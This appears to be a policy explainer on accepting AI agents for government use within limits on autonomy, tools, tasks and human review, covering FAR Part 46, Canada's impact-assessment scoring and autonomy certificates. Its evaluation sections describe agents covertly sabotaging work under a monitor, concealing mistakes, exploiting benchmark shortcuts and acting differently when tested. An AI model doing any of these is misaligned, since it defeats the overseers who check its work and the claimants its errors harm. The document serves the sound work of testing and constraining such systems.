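# Accepting AI Systems for Government Use With Limits on Autonomy, Tools and Tasks

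## What it means to accept an AI system with conditions

Conditional acceptance of an AI system means taking delivery of it for use only within stated limits. The limits may cover what the system does without human involvement, which tools it can use, which tasks it takes on, or how its output must be reviewed before it takes effect. Conditional acceptance matters most to a government agency that tests a system before buying it and gets mixed results.

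Suppose a benefits agency wants an agent to handle its post. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a code interpreter. The agent would read a claimant's letter, look up the file, draft a reply and, if needed, change the payment record. The agency tests it on a few hundred old cases. The drafts are good, but the payment changes are wrong in one case out of twenty. The testers also run 300 separate trials designed to give the agent a chance to hide its mistakes from the person checking its work, and it never does.

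If the agency can only pass or fail the agent, it must either reject a good drafting tool or give write access to the payment records to an agent that makes an error in one of every twenty changes. More sensibly, it could accept the agent for letters only, or let it propose payment changes that a claims officer then makes. Before choosing, the agency has to know what it gives up by accepting the agent at all.

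### What the buyer gives up

In American federal purchasing, acceptance is a formal act with legal consequences. It is covered in Part 46, on quality assurance, of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying. The current text, the *FAR Overhaul*, defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods for the government or approves services that a contractor has performed. The contracting officer, who signs and administers the contract, is responsible for acceptance. By accepting, the officer ordinarily acknowledges that the delivery meets the contract's quality and quantity requirements.

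Under the standard clause for fixed-price goods, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the government may, before acceptance, reject goods that do not conform or make the contractor correct them. If the contractor fails to act promptly, the government may have the work done at the contractor's expense or terminate the contract for default. The government loses most of these rights once the officer accepts the goods, because acceptance is conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and whatever else the contract provides for. A latent defect is, roughly, one that a reasonable inspection would not have found.

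This is awkward for a buyer who tests thoroughly. The benefits agency found the payment errors in its own trials, so it could hardly call them latent afterwards. An agency that accepts a system with a bad test result on file, and with no other protection in the contract, has probably accepted the bad result too. Doing nothing is also risky, because silence can, in certain cases, amount to acceptance as a matter of law. Part 46 requires prompt notice of rejection for this reason.

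A second difficulty is that conformity depends largely on what the contract requires. If the contract has no term about payment accuracy or concealment, an agent that does badly on both may still conform, and the officer has weak grounds for rejecting it. So someone has to write the requirement into the contract before the test for the result to carry much legal weight.

If the agency is buying a commercial service rather than fixed-price goods, the rules favor relying on the contractor. According to *12.402 Acceptance*, a section of the older codified text, the usual acceptance paragraph for commercial purchases assumes that the government will rely on the contractor's assurances. Under the same section, that paragraph is generally appropriate for noncomplex purchases, but other procedures may suit complex ones. The overhauled Part 46 likewise directs the government to rely on the contractor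 for all the inspection and testing that commercial services need before delivery. An agency may still run its own tests, since no contract may preclude government inspection. But an agency that wants its own tests to decide acceptance would do well to write them into the contract as an acceptance procedure.

### Two meanings of conditional acceptance

In Part 46 of the FAR, conditional acceptance covers supplies or services that "do not conform to contract quality requirements, or are otherwise incomplete", and that the contractor must correct or complete by a specified date. It works much like the list of faults that the buyer of a new house gives the builder. The benefits agency needs a different kind of conditional acceptance.

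The contracting officer ordinarily must reject anything with a critical or major nonconformance if the contractor cannot correct it within the delivery schedule. A nonconformance is critical if it is likely to create a hazard or prevent a vital agency mission, and major if it is likely to cause failure or make the item materially less usable. Economy or urgency can justify an exception. To make one, the officer needs advice from technical staff that the item is safe to use and will perform its intended purpose, information on the nature and extent of the nonconformance, a recommendation with reasons, and a view on how to adjust the contract. The office responsible for the technical requirements must also agree. The officer then withholds part of the payment, generally at least enough to cover the cost of correction and the related profit, and records the basis for the amount.

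Accepting a system for limited use differs in most respects from accepting a defective system that the vendor must repair. A system accepted for limited use may meet every term of the contract and still be a poor choice for some of the work that staff would like to give it. The condition binds the people who use the system, and sometimes the vendor, for as long as they use it, because there may be no repair that would end it. Withholding money from the vendor also doesn't stop a clerk from connecting the agent to the payment records.

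Both kinds of condition can occur in one purchase. Suppose the contract requires a log of every action the agent takes, and the delivered version does not produce one. The officer could accept it conditionally in the FAR's sense, with the log due by 1 March and part of the price withheld, and the agency could bar the agent from payment records until then. Part 46 provides for the deadline and the withheld money, but the restriction on use has to come from elsewhere, because the acceptance rules have no category for conforming goods that the buyer accepts for only some purposes.

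Under Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, acceptance is subject to the other terms of the contract, so the parties can write limits on an AI system's use into those terms. Part 46 also defines criticality by how an item is used. One item may have several applications, and an application is critical if failure could injure people or jeopardise a vital mission. For example, drafting letters and changing payments are two applications of the same AI agent. In the regulation, this distinction determines how much quality assurance a contract needs, but an agency could also use it to decide which applications to accept the agent for.

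Even the narrow procedure was not widely used when the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA amended the rules on it. In their notice in the Federal Register (1999), the agencies expected little effect on small businesses because the use of conditional acceptance "is not widespread".

The wording of Part 46 could still change. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began issuing replacement text for agencies to adopt through class deviations, which are standing departures from the codified rules. Virtually all agencies have adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), including the Commerce Department in its *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*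 has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the new Part 46 since 1 February 2026. The change makes no difference to acceptance and conditional acceptance, since the definitions match those in the codified *Subpart 46.1* (2026).

Formal rulemaking is separate and slower. By 18 September 2026 the Council had released eight of twelve planned proposed rules, none of which covered Part 46, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). On 9 November an Office of Management and Budget official described the rewrite as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). Anyone drafting a contract should check the text again.

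### Four kinds of restriction

The acceptance rules do not supply the limits, so the agency has to write them, and it should word them carefully. It should define "agent", for example. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people use the term for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a multi-step objective independently and systems that adapt over time, though the three need different tests. The agency also needs to know whether software can enforce each limit or whether the limit depends entirely on how people behave.

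An autonomy cap limits what the system may do without a person deciding or approving. For the benefits agency, the cap might allow the agent to prepare a change to a payment record but not to commit it. Published scales divide autonomy into levels, but a cap can be a single plain rule like this one. Software can enforce it well, because the agency can give the agent an account with no right to commit changes, or stop it after a fixed number of steps. But software cannot ensure that the claims officer really makes the decision. If the officer copies across whatever the agent proposes, the agent is in effect setting payments, even though the cap is formally met.

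A tool list names the tools the system may use and excludes all others. A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch information or to act on something outside itself. The benefits agency might permit read-only search of case files and a document editor, but leave out email and the browser. Software enforces this restriction better than the other three, since an agent cannot call a tool that nobody has connected. However, a permitted tool can sometimes do the work of an excluded one. A code interpreter with network access can do most of what a browser does, so the list has to state what each tool may reach as well as its name. If the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor also controls some of the connections, so the agency cannot confirm what the agent can reach by checking only its own settings.

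Limits on task domains are harder to enforce. The agency might allow the agent to handle changes of address and requests for forms, but not appeals or suspected fraud. Software can help by sending only certain kinds of letter to the agent, or by using a classifier to refuse requests that look out of bounds. But an employee can still paste part of a fraud file into the drafting window and ask for a summary. The text of a request often does not show its purpose, so the agency has to rely mostly on training, supervision and later checks of the records. Where a forbidden domain has its own database, the agency can enforce the limit better by denying the agent access to that database, which turns the task limit into a tool limit.

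Human review means that a person examines an output or action before it takes effect and has the power to refuse it. Checking it afterwards is auditing, which can find a wrong payment but cannot prevent one. The agency might require a claims officer to approve every letter that refuses a benefit. Software can hold each letter until someone presses a button, but it cannot ensure that the person reads it. An officer with 400 letters to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks, and will probably stop checking them against the file early in the day. Reviewers may also misjudge when they are needed. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when a person had to take over. A term that requires review should therefore set the reviewer's workload and require that the reviewer receive the case file as well as the agent's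 account of it.

### What autonomy and sabotage evaluations measure

An autonomy evaluation tests how long and complex a task a system can complete without human help. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a property of the system. The autonomy level in a contract, by contrast, is how much autonomy the agency permits, which can be very little even for a very capable agent.

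A typical test begins with a set of tasks that the testers can score objectively, from a few minutes' work to several days'. Skilled people do the tasks first, and the testers time them. Then the agent attempts each task several times in a closed computing environment, with tools but no help. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the testers fit a curve to the results, commonly of the form

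P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, and a and b come from the data. The headline figure is often the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

An agency should not cap task length at the 50% point, the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, because few offices could accept that failure rate. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 50% point of four hours and a slope b of 0.6 would have an 80% point of about 48 minutes and a 99% point of just over one minute on the same curve. The 99% estimate is uncertain because it comes from the far end of a fitted curve, where a few unusual tasks can change it a lot. Still, it gives a better idea of what the agent can do unattended than the four-hour figure does.

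The score also reflects the whole system tested, including the software around the model and the tools it had. Agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and evaluations seldom detect this, according to work by Kapoor and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite. Someone should read a sample of the logs before relying on the score. To draw up a list of permitted tools, the agency can test the agent with each tool separately. One benchmark in Lassiter and Bent's survey counts a response as correct only if the agent chose every tool and parameter correctly, or made no call when none was needed. An agent might do well by that standard with the case search and badly with the payment system.

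A sabotage evaluation tests whether an AI system can covertly undermine its assigned work or the oversight it is under, and whether it does so without being told to. The two questions need separate experiments. To measure capability, testers instruct the agent to commit sabotage. They might ask it to answer a batch of letters and secretly alter one bank account number while a person or a second AI system monitors its actions. The score is the share of runs in which the agent completes the hidden task and the monitor misses it. To measure propensity, which is what the system tends to do when it has the opportunity, testers give no such instruction. They build a situation in which covert misbehaviour is possible and perhaps useful to the agent's assigned goal, and count how often it happens. The benefits agency's 300 trials measured propensity.

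If an agent cannot carry out the hidden task even when told to, its inclinations matter less, provided the testers tried hard to draw the ability out and the vendor does not later change the model. If it can, but has shown no tendency to, the agency is relying on its good behaviour and should choose limits that would hold if that behaviour failed, such as giving it no account that can commit payments and keeping a log it cannot edit. If the agent sabotaged the work unprompted, even a few times in several hundred, the agency has a reason to refuse it or send it back to the vendor. A tighter cap is a poor response because the agent's work within the cap is also suspect.

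Honest mistakes need yet another response. A claims officer who audits a random 5% of cases will see about 5% of the agent's honest mistakes, which is enough to estimate how common they are. But an agent that can tell which cases get less scrutiny could sabotage only those, and an audit of the cases that usually get checked would then underestimate how often it does so.

### What a clean test shows

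The agency found no concealment in 300 trials, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound for 300 trials is about 1%.

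With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An agent that conceals its mistakes once in every hundred opportunities would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. In a month with 10,000 such opportunities, it would conceal about 100 mistakes. The agency would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to only about 1.6%, though the people deciding whether to accept the system may react more strongly than that change would suggest.

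An agency can easily overstate how independent its test runs are. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing each time, the agency has closer to 30 observations, and the bound is near 10%. The scoring must also be reliable, especially in a test for concealment, because a run with successful concealment looks like a clean run. If the graders catch only half of the cases, the bound for 300 independent runs doubles from 1% to 2%.

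The bound assumes that real use involves situations like those in the test, in roughly the same proportions. Old letters, a practice database and a patient tester may be a poor sample of a busy office in benefit season, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Running the same test more times does not solve these problems, but restricting the agent helps to some extent. If the agent handles only the kinds of letter it met in testing, with only the tools it had there, its working conditions are closer to those that produced the 1%. Each tool or task that the agency adds later makes those conditions less similar.

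## Canada's rule tying human review to a risk score

Since 1 April 2020, new automated decision systems in Canada's federal departments have had to comply with a directive that bases restrictions on a risk score, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. A department answers a questionnaire about its project, and the resulting score places the project in one of four risk tiers, called impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. In a benefits agency under this scheme, the level would determine whether a claims officer must approve an AI agent's payment changes.

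The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is roughly one by an authorised official that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the directive by having a person make the final decision. An agent that proposes changes to benefit payments would fall under the directive, while one that tidies up internal meeting notes probably would not.

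### From answers to a level

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, together almost two thirds of the maximum. Questions about the project are worth up to 22 points, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.

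Mitigation answers, which cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, are scored separately, up to a maximum of 77 points. A department that scores at least 80% on mitigation, or 62 points, deducts 15% from its raw score. A lower mitigation score brings no deduction. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the level and therefore the department's duties.

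| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Set points for human intervention; a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
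| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The percentage bands are current, but the duties in the table come from the directive before the Secretariat amended it on 24 June 2025. The amendment's aims included strengthening the accountability of senior officials and improving testing and monitoring. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the level, but a department should check the exact duties in the amended text. Under the older text, a department could also meet the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

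The deduction for mitigation can lower a project's level if its raw score is just above a boundary. If the benefits agency's payment agent collects 95 of 169 risk points, or 56%, it falls in Level III, and a claims officer has to make the final decision on every payment change. If the agency also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%. That puts the project in Level II, where the agent may change payments without human involvement. The deduction has the same effect on any raw score between about 51% and 58%.

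Departments earn many of the mitigation points for useful safeguards, such as an audit trail or a way for clients to challenge a decision. But a department can use these points to drop human review, even if the safeguards that earned them work only after a payment has gone out.

The rule for unknown answers is also odd. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions, because an unknown answer gets the same score as the safest one. The rule therefore helps departments that buy proprietary models, since they may know little about how those models arrive at their outputs.

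### One assessment worked through

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list every answer and its points for a real system. The department recalculates employment insurance claims when new information comes in. It has done about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and during the pandemic the number rose above 1.7 million. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers can work on the rest.

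The department's answers totaled 30 risk points. Eighteen came from questions about data: four for using personal information, four for combining several sources, four for interfacing with other IT systems, and six for smaller items. Partial automation added two points, the consequences of not deploying the system added two, and the category of decision, social assistance, added one. The department described the effects as reversible and brief, which added one point each. It also chose "little to no impact" for rights; equality and privacy; health; economic interests; and the environment, again at one point each.

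The mitigation score was 29, too low for the deduction, so the current score stayed at 30 and the project was rated Level I. The department used an older version of the tool. Thirty points would be about 18% of today's maximum, which is also Level I. However, the Secretariat has since added more detailed questions, so the same project might score differently now.

At Level I, the department needed no peer review, notice to claimants, staff training or special approval, and the system could decide without direct human involvement. The department still had to publish a general explanation of how the system works and what a claimant can do about a decision. It also described two safeguards of its own: agents check a random sample of the claims with no expected change, and an officer does the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file. The second safeguard is weak for the people most at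 risk, since someone who doesn't know they are owed money has little reason to ask.

The assessment gives an accuracy figure of 90% for identifying claims with no change in benefits. This could mean that nine in ten of the claims the model labels "no change" really have none. If the department then closed 100,000 such claims, it would close about 10,000 wrongly, including some from people who were underpaid. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of all the claims with no change and sends the rest to officers unnecessarily. That would take some staff time, but the figure would not show how many underpaid claimants have their claims wrongly closed. An agency deciding whether to accept the model would need to know which meaning is correct. The difference doesn't affect the risk score, because the department cites the figure only as its reason for choosing "little to no impact" on economic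 interests.

### What the level does not depend on

Test results can affect a Canadian impact level only through the judgment of whoever fills in the form. The Secretariat's listed risk areas include whether the algorithm can explain its outputs, whether it will keep learning while in use, how vulnerable the project is to exploitation, and how well the system performs for clients with different personal characteristics. None of the listed areas is for the result of an autonomy or sabotage evaluation.

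The benefits agency might have to choose between two agents, one that concealed no mistakes in 300 trials and one that concealed mistakes in 30 of 300. Both would read the same letters, use the same database and change the same payments, so the agency would give nearly the same answers for both and probably get the same level. If that level were II, the directive would let either agent work without a reviewer.

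The directive does require testing, but the results don't change the risk score. Under the text before the 2025 amendment, a department had to develop processes to test the data and the model for unintended biases and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes, and then to monitor outcomes on a schedule. These duties apply at every level, and a sensible official might well delay the launch after a bad result. The same text required a department with a proprietary system to keep the right to test it for an audit or investigation, and to hold a copy of every released version. That would be hard to arrange for a large model that runs only on the vendor's servers.

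The same gap appears when the model changes. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. If a vendor replaces the model behind the benefits agency's agent with a newer one, the agent may still do the same job with the same data. The agency could review every answer in the assessment, change none and keep its old level, even though the 300 trials were run on a model it no longer uses.

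Scoring the use still makes sense, because the consequences of a wrong decision matter whatever the model is like, and a department can estimate them before it has anything to test. But for an AI agent, the level works better as a minimum. The agency could add to the level's restrictions after a bad test result, but not remove any after a good one. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the campaign group AIGS Canada, goes further and calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, comparable to the safeguards in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A department that had to write one would find it hard to leave out its own test results.

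### How much the published assessments prove

Departments must publish their final assessment results, and many have. The Open Government Portal lists assessments for a hiring pilot at the Treasury Board Secretariat itself, tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees, and a border agency reporting programme that uses facial recognition. These assessments tell outsiders more than they usually learn about a government's software, but publication only shows that a department answered the questions, not that its answers are true.

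In the employment insurance assessment, the department reported that it had documented processes for testing its data for bias, resolving data quality problems and managing outdated data. It earned points for each, but reported that none of the documentation was public. It also said that the system would interface with other IT systems, which is hard to reconcile with its answer that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other. Both answers appeared in the published form, which is meant to set safeguards. Correcting either one would not have changed the level, and a single assessment doesn't show how common such contradictions are.

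The government mostly enforces the directive internally. Under the directive, the consequences of non-compliance can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. Mabkhout, in *Directive*, a legal commentary that uses the Canadian directive as its example, argues that instruments of this kind are not truly legally binding. A claimant who suspects that a department scored its system's risk too low may therefore have trouble challenging the score.

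### The case against relying on a reviewer

At Levels III and IV, the main restriction is that a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like this protect people much less than governments suppose. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is close to what a contract term on human review would require.

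Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned disputed American risk assessment tools, either those used in criminal justice or the Allegheny County Family Screening Tool. He coded each document for its central principle and any mechanism it offered to make oversight work. The wording varies widely. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, while Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

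Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms. When they did, they usually had reservations about it, particularly because people tend to rely too much on an algorithm's advice. He then compared the policies with empirical research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded from most of it that "people cannot reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions".

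In his view this makes the policies worse than useless, because an agency that would otherwise have to reject a faulty algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will check the output. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who signed. The Canadian questionnaire has this problem to a small degree, since it gives points for letting people override a model and for logging the overrides, even if nobody ever overrides it. Employment and Social Development Canada earned two mitigation points for the first and one for the second.

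Green's evidence has limits here. He reviewed existing research and did not observe the 41 policies in operation. In many of his examples, a judge or social worker receives a prediction about a person's future and can't look up the right answer. A claims officer checking a payment change against a letter and a case file often can, and might do better as a result. But an agent may take dozens of steps before it proposes the change, and the officer may see only a summary of them. It's hard to say whether reviewers of agents will do better or worse overall than the people in the older studies. Still, I think Green shows fairly clearly that an agency shouldn't count review as a safeguard merely because a policy requires it.

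Green would let governments keep using algorithms with human oversight, but only under stricter conditions. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would publish this justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. Green says an agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a reviewer. Canada's scheme already includes publication and, at the higher levels, approval by senior officials or ministers. But Green's demand for evidence about the reviewers would be new, at least compared with the pre-2025 duties. Those duties include training for staff at the higher levels, but the rule on human involvement requires only intervention points and a human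 final decision.

### When review counts in American federal hiring

An agency could reply to Green that review fails when managers set it up badly. Reviewers may do well if they have enough time, information that doesn't come from the system they are checking, and the authority to refuse. Green's proposal would allow such oversight if an agency can show that it works.

The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has turned part of this reply into guidance. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) interprets the government-wide rules on "high-impact" AI for agencies that use AI in hiring. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to employment. The agency must then apply minimum risk practices or seek a waiver. Kupor, who directs the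 office, wants agencies to adopt more AI, and most of the memo explains how common uses can avoid being classed as high-impact.

Kupor writes that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use from the high-impact category, and that an output can be a principal basis for a decision even when an official formally approves it. The classification depends on where the justification for the decision actually comes from. It comes from the official's work if the official examines the underlying record, evaluates it against the requirements and reaches an independent conclusion. If officials in practice simply approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of how the workflow is documented.

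In one of the memo's examples, résumé screening, the AI may find and summarise the parts of an application that bear on the minimum qualifications, with references to the original documents. The official must consider the whole application and be able to justify the result from the source documents. The agency must establish the AI's accuracy through sampling, paying particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant. The use counts as high-impact if the AI recommends rejecting someone and the official's recorded reasons only restate the AI's.

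In Canada, a project's estimated impact determines whether a person must decide, whereas under the hiring memo, what the person actually does helps determine whether the use counts as high-impact. The American approach does more to address Green's criticism, because an agency gains nothing by having a nominal reviewer. But it also creates an incentive that Green would recognise, because an agency that can document independent review avoids the minimum practices. The agency therefore has a reason to produce good documentation, and an official can write a paragraph of reasons after reading only the summary. The memo's emphasis on speed adds to the problem, since agencies are also supposed to reduce the average time to hire to 80 days.

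The memo also has limited force, because Kupor presents the assessments as his office's views, which the Office of Management and Budget has not formally adopted, and each agency remains responsible for its own determination. Its conditions are sensible, but it includes no measurements of how often officials who follow them catch an error, so an agency would have to trust that they are sufficient.

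Before it accepts the agent, the benefits agency could test whether officers using it make fewer mistakes than either the officers or the agent alone. It could plant known errors in a trial queue and give the cases to officers at the workload they would have in practice, with some officers using the agent's proposals and others working only from the file. Once the agent is in use, approval rates give a cruder check. If 5% of proposed changes are wrong and officers refuse only 1% of all proposals, at least four out of five wrong changes are getting through.

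In some of the planted cases, the agent's summary should misstate what is in the file, as it would if the agent were concealing a mistake. An officer who reads only the summary has almost no chance of catching the problem. If officers miss most of these cases even with the file open, the agency should not rely on review to make up for a bad sabotage result.

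## The proposal for autonomy certificates

A Canadian impact level describes the job, so it stays the same whichever agent does the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a limit on the agent itself. An independent body would test the agent and issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest autonomy level the agent may operate at. The benefits agency could then buy an agent with a certified limit, but it would still have to find out what that limit prevents.

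### One agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their running example, the model, the tools and the computer stay the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

The benefits agency's agent could run as a case-file assistant at any of the five levels. It can search case files, draft letters and change payment records, for example when a claimant writes that her rent has gone up.

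| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the claims officer does | Control the officer must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Summarises the letter or finds the old tenancy agreement on request | Plans and works the case | Planning the work; calling on the agent or approving its actions |
| 2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, collects documents, writes the reply | Edits the plan, works out the new payment | Taking work over or handing it back; a shared view of progress |
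| 3, consultant | Does most of the case, asks whether a lodger counts as part of the household | Answers questions and requests changes | A way to give detailed feedback as well as approval |
| 4, approver | Does the whole case, stops before changing the payment | Approves or refuses | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the officer can set |
| 5, observer | Changes the payment and sends the letter | Reads the log | An emergency off switch |

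The suitable level depends on the task, so a higher level is not a better grade. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work and level 4 well suited to work with many minor decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a closed test environment.

A rule against unapproved payment changes is compatible with four of the five levels, because the officer can keep the final say on the payment up to level 4. The levels differ in how much she knows about the case when the approval request arrives. At level 1 she has worked the case herself, while at level 4 she may have seen only the agent's proposal.

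### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it could do calculations all day without supervision.

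By contrast, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as a capability boundary, the most complex class of tasks that an agent completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability.

Feng and colleagues' idea that a developer can set autonomy separately from capability works much better for limits that software enforces from outside the model. For example, an agent can't commit payments if its account has no right to, however capable the model is. But if the account has that right and a prompt tells the agent to ask before doing anything important, the limit depends on the model's judgment and on whether it follows the prompt. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to identify consequential actions, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky ones. They leave both problems open.

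### From application to lapse

The agent's developer applies for the certificate and gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent, privately deployed for testing, and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, and a developer could include one in the other. For example, evidence that an agent reliably consults its user could support an argument that it is safe for a high-stakes task.

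The certifying body runs its own private tests. If the tests support the autonomy case, the body issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company could do this work.

To find the level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help. The evaluator chooses a success threshold, T, and proceeds as follows:

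1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper adds level 4 involvement, such as approving and rejecting actions.
3. The helper becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches T, and records the help given.
4. The evaluator assigns a level from that record.

Reaching level 1 this way takes five rounds, so an evaluator may start from a guess and move up or down.

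The result depends heavily on T and on the helper. The benefits agency's agent gets 95% of payment changes right. With T at 90%, it passes alone and is at level 5. With T at 99%, it reaches level 4 only with an officer who corrects at least four out of five wrong changes. An officer who corrects only half brings it to 97.5%, so she would have to become more involved and the level would fall. A fresh helper in a test may also catch more errors than an officer with hundreds of cases waiting.

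A more basic problem with using this evaluation to set a cap is that it may not show why an agent needs an approver. Software might stop the agent from committing payments, or the agent might commit them freely and get too many wrong. Both agents could be rated level 4, but only the one that software stops would wait if the officer were away. The certifier should therefore also test what the agent does when nobody answers. Because the sketched evaluation counts task success, it wouldn't reveal whether the agent conceals mistakes, so a sabotage evaluation would have to supply that evidence.

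Code inspection could help. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the orchestration code (the software that runs the model) for impact and oversight. Feng and colleagues reply that this preliminary check needs few resources but misses how agent and user interact. They're right about the interaction, but reading the code is probably better for finding ways to bypass the approval step.

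The certificate sets a maximum autonomy level for one technical specification, including the model, prompts and tools, in one operating environment. It is stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. The proposal includes no expiry date, but a change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database. The developer must then apply again, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change is minor.

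### Two risk scores from 2026

An autonomy level doesn't measure how much harm an agent could do. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do the same thing. Two schemes from 2026 combine autonomy with other risks to place an agent in a risk tier.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use Feng's levels along with twelve dimensions, each with a score from 1 to 3:

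- Autonomy, decision scope, action authority and control over other agents
- System reach, blast radius (how widely a failure could do harm) and reversibility
- Temporal coupling (whether actions feed into later ones) and persistence (what the agent remembers)
- Data sensitivity, aggregation risk and data egress paths (the ways data can leave)

The assessor averages the scores for the dimensions that apply. An agent is in Tier 3, the highest risk, if any dimension scores 3 or if the agent runs at autonomy level 5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. Tier 1 requires every dimension to score 1 and the average to be below 1.5. Running at level 3 or 4 can also move a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

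Under these rules, the average never affects the tier. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1. A single 2 is enough for Tier 2, and a single 3 for Tier 3, whatever the average. The highest score alone separates low from medium risk, although Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps.

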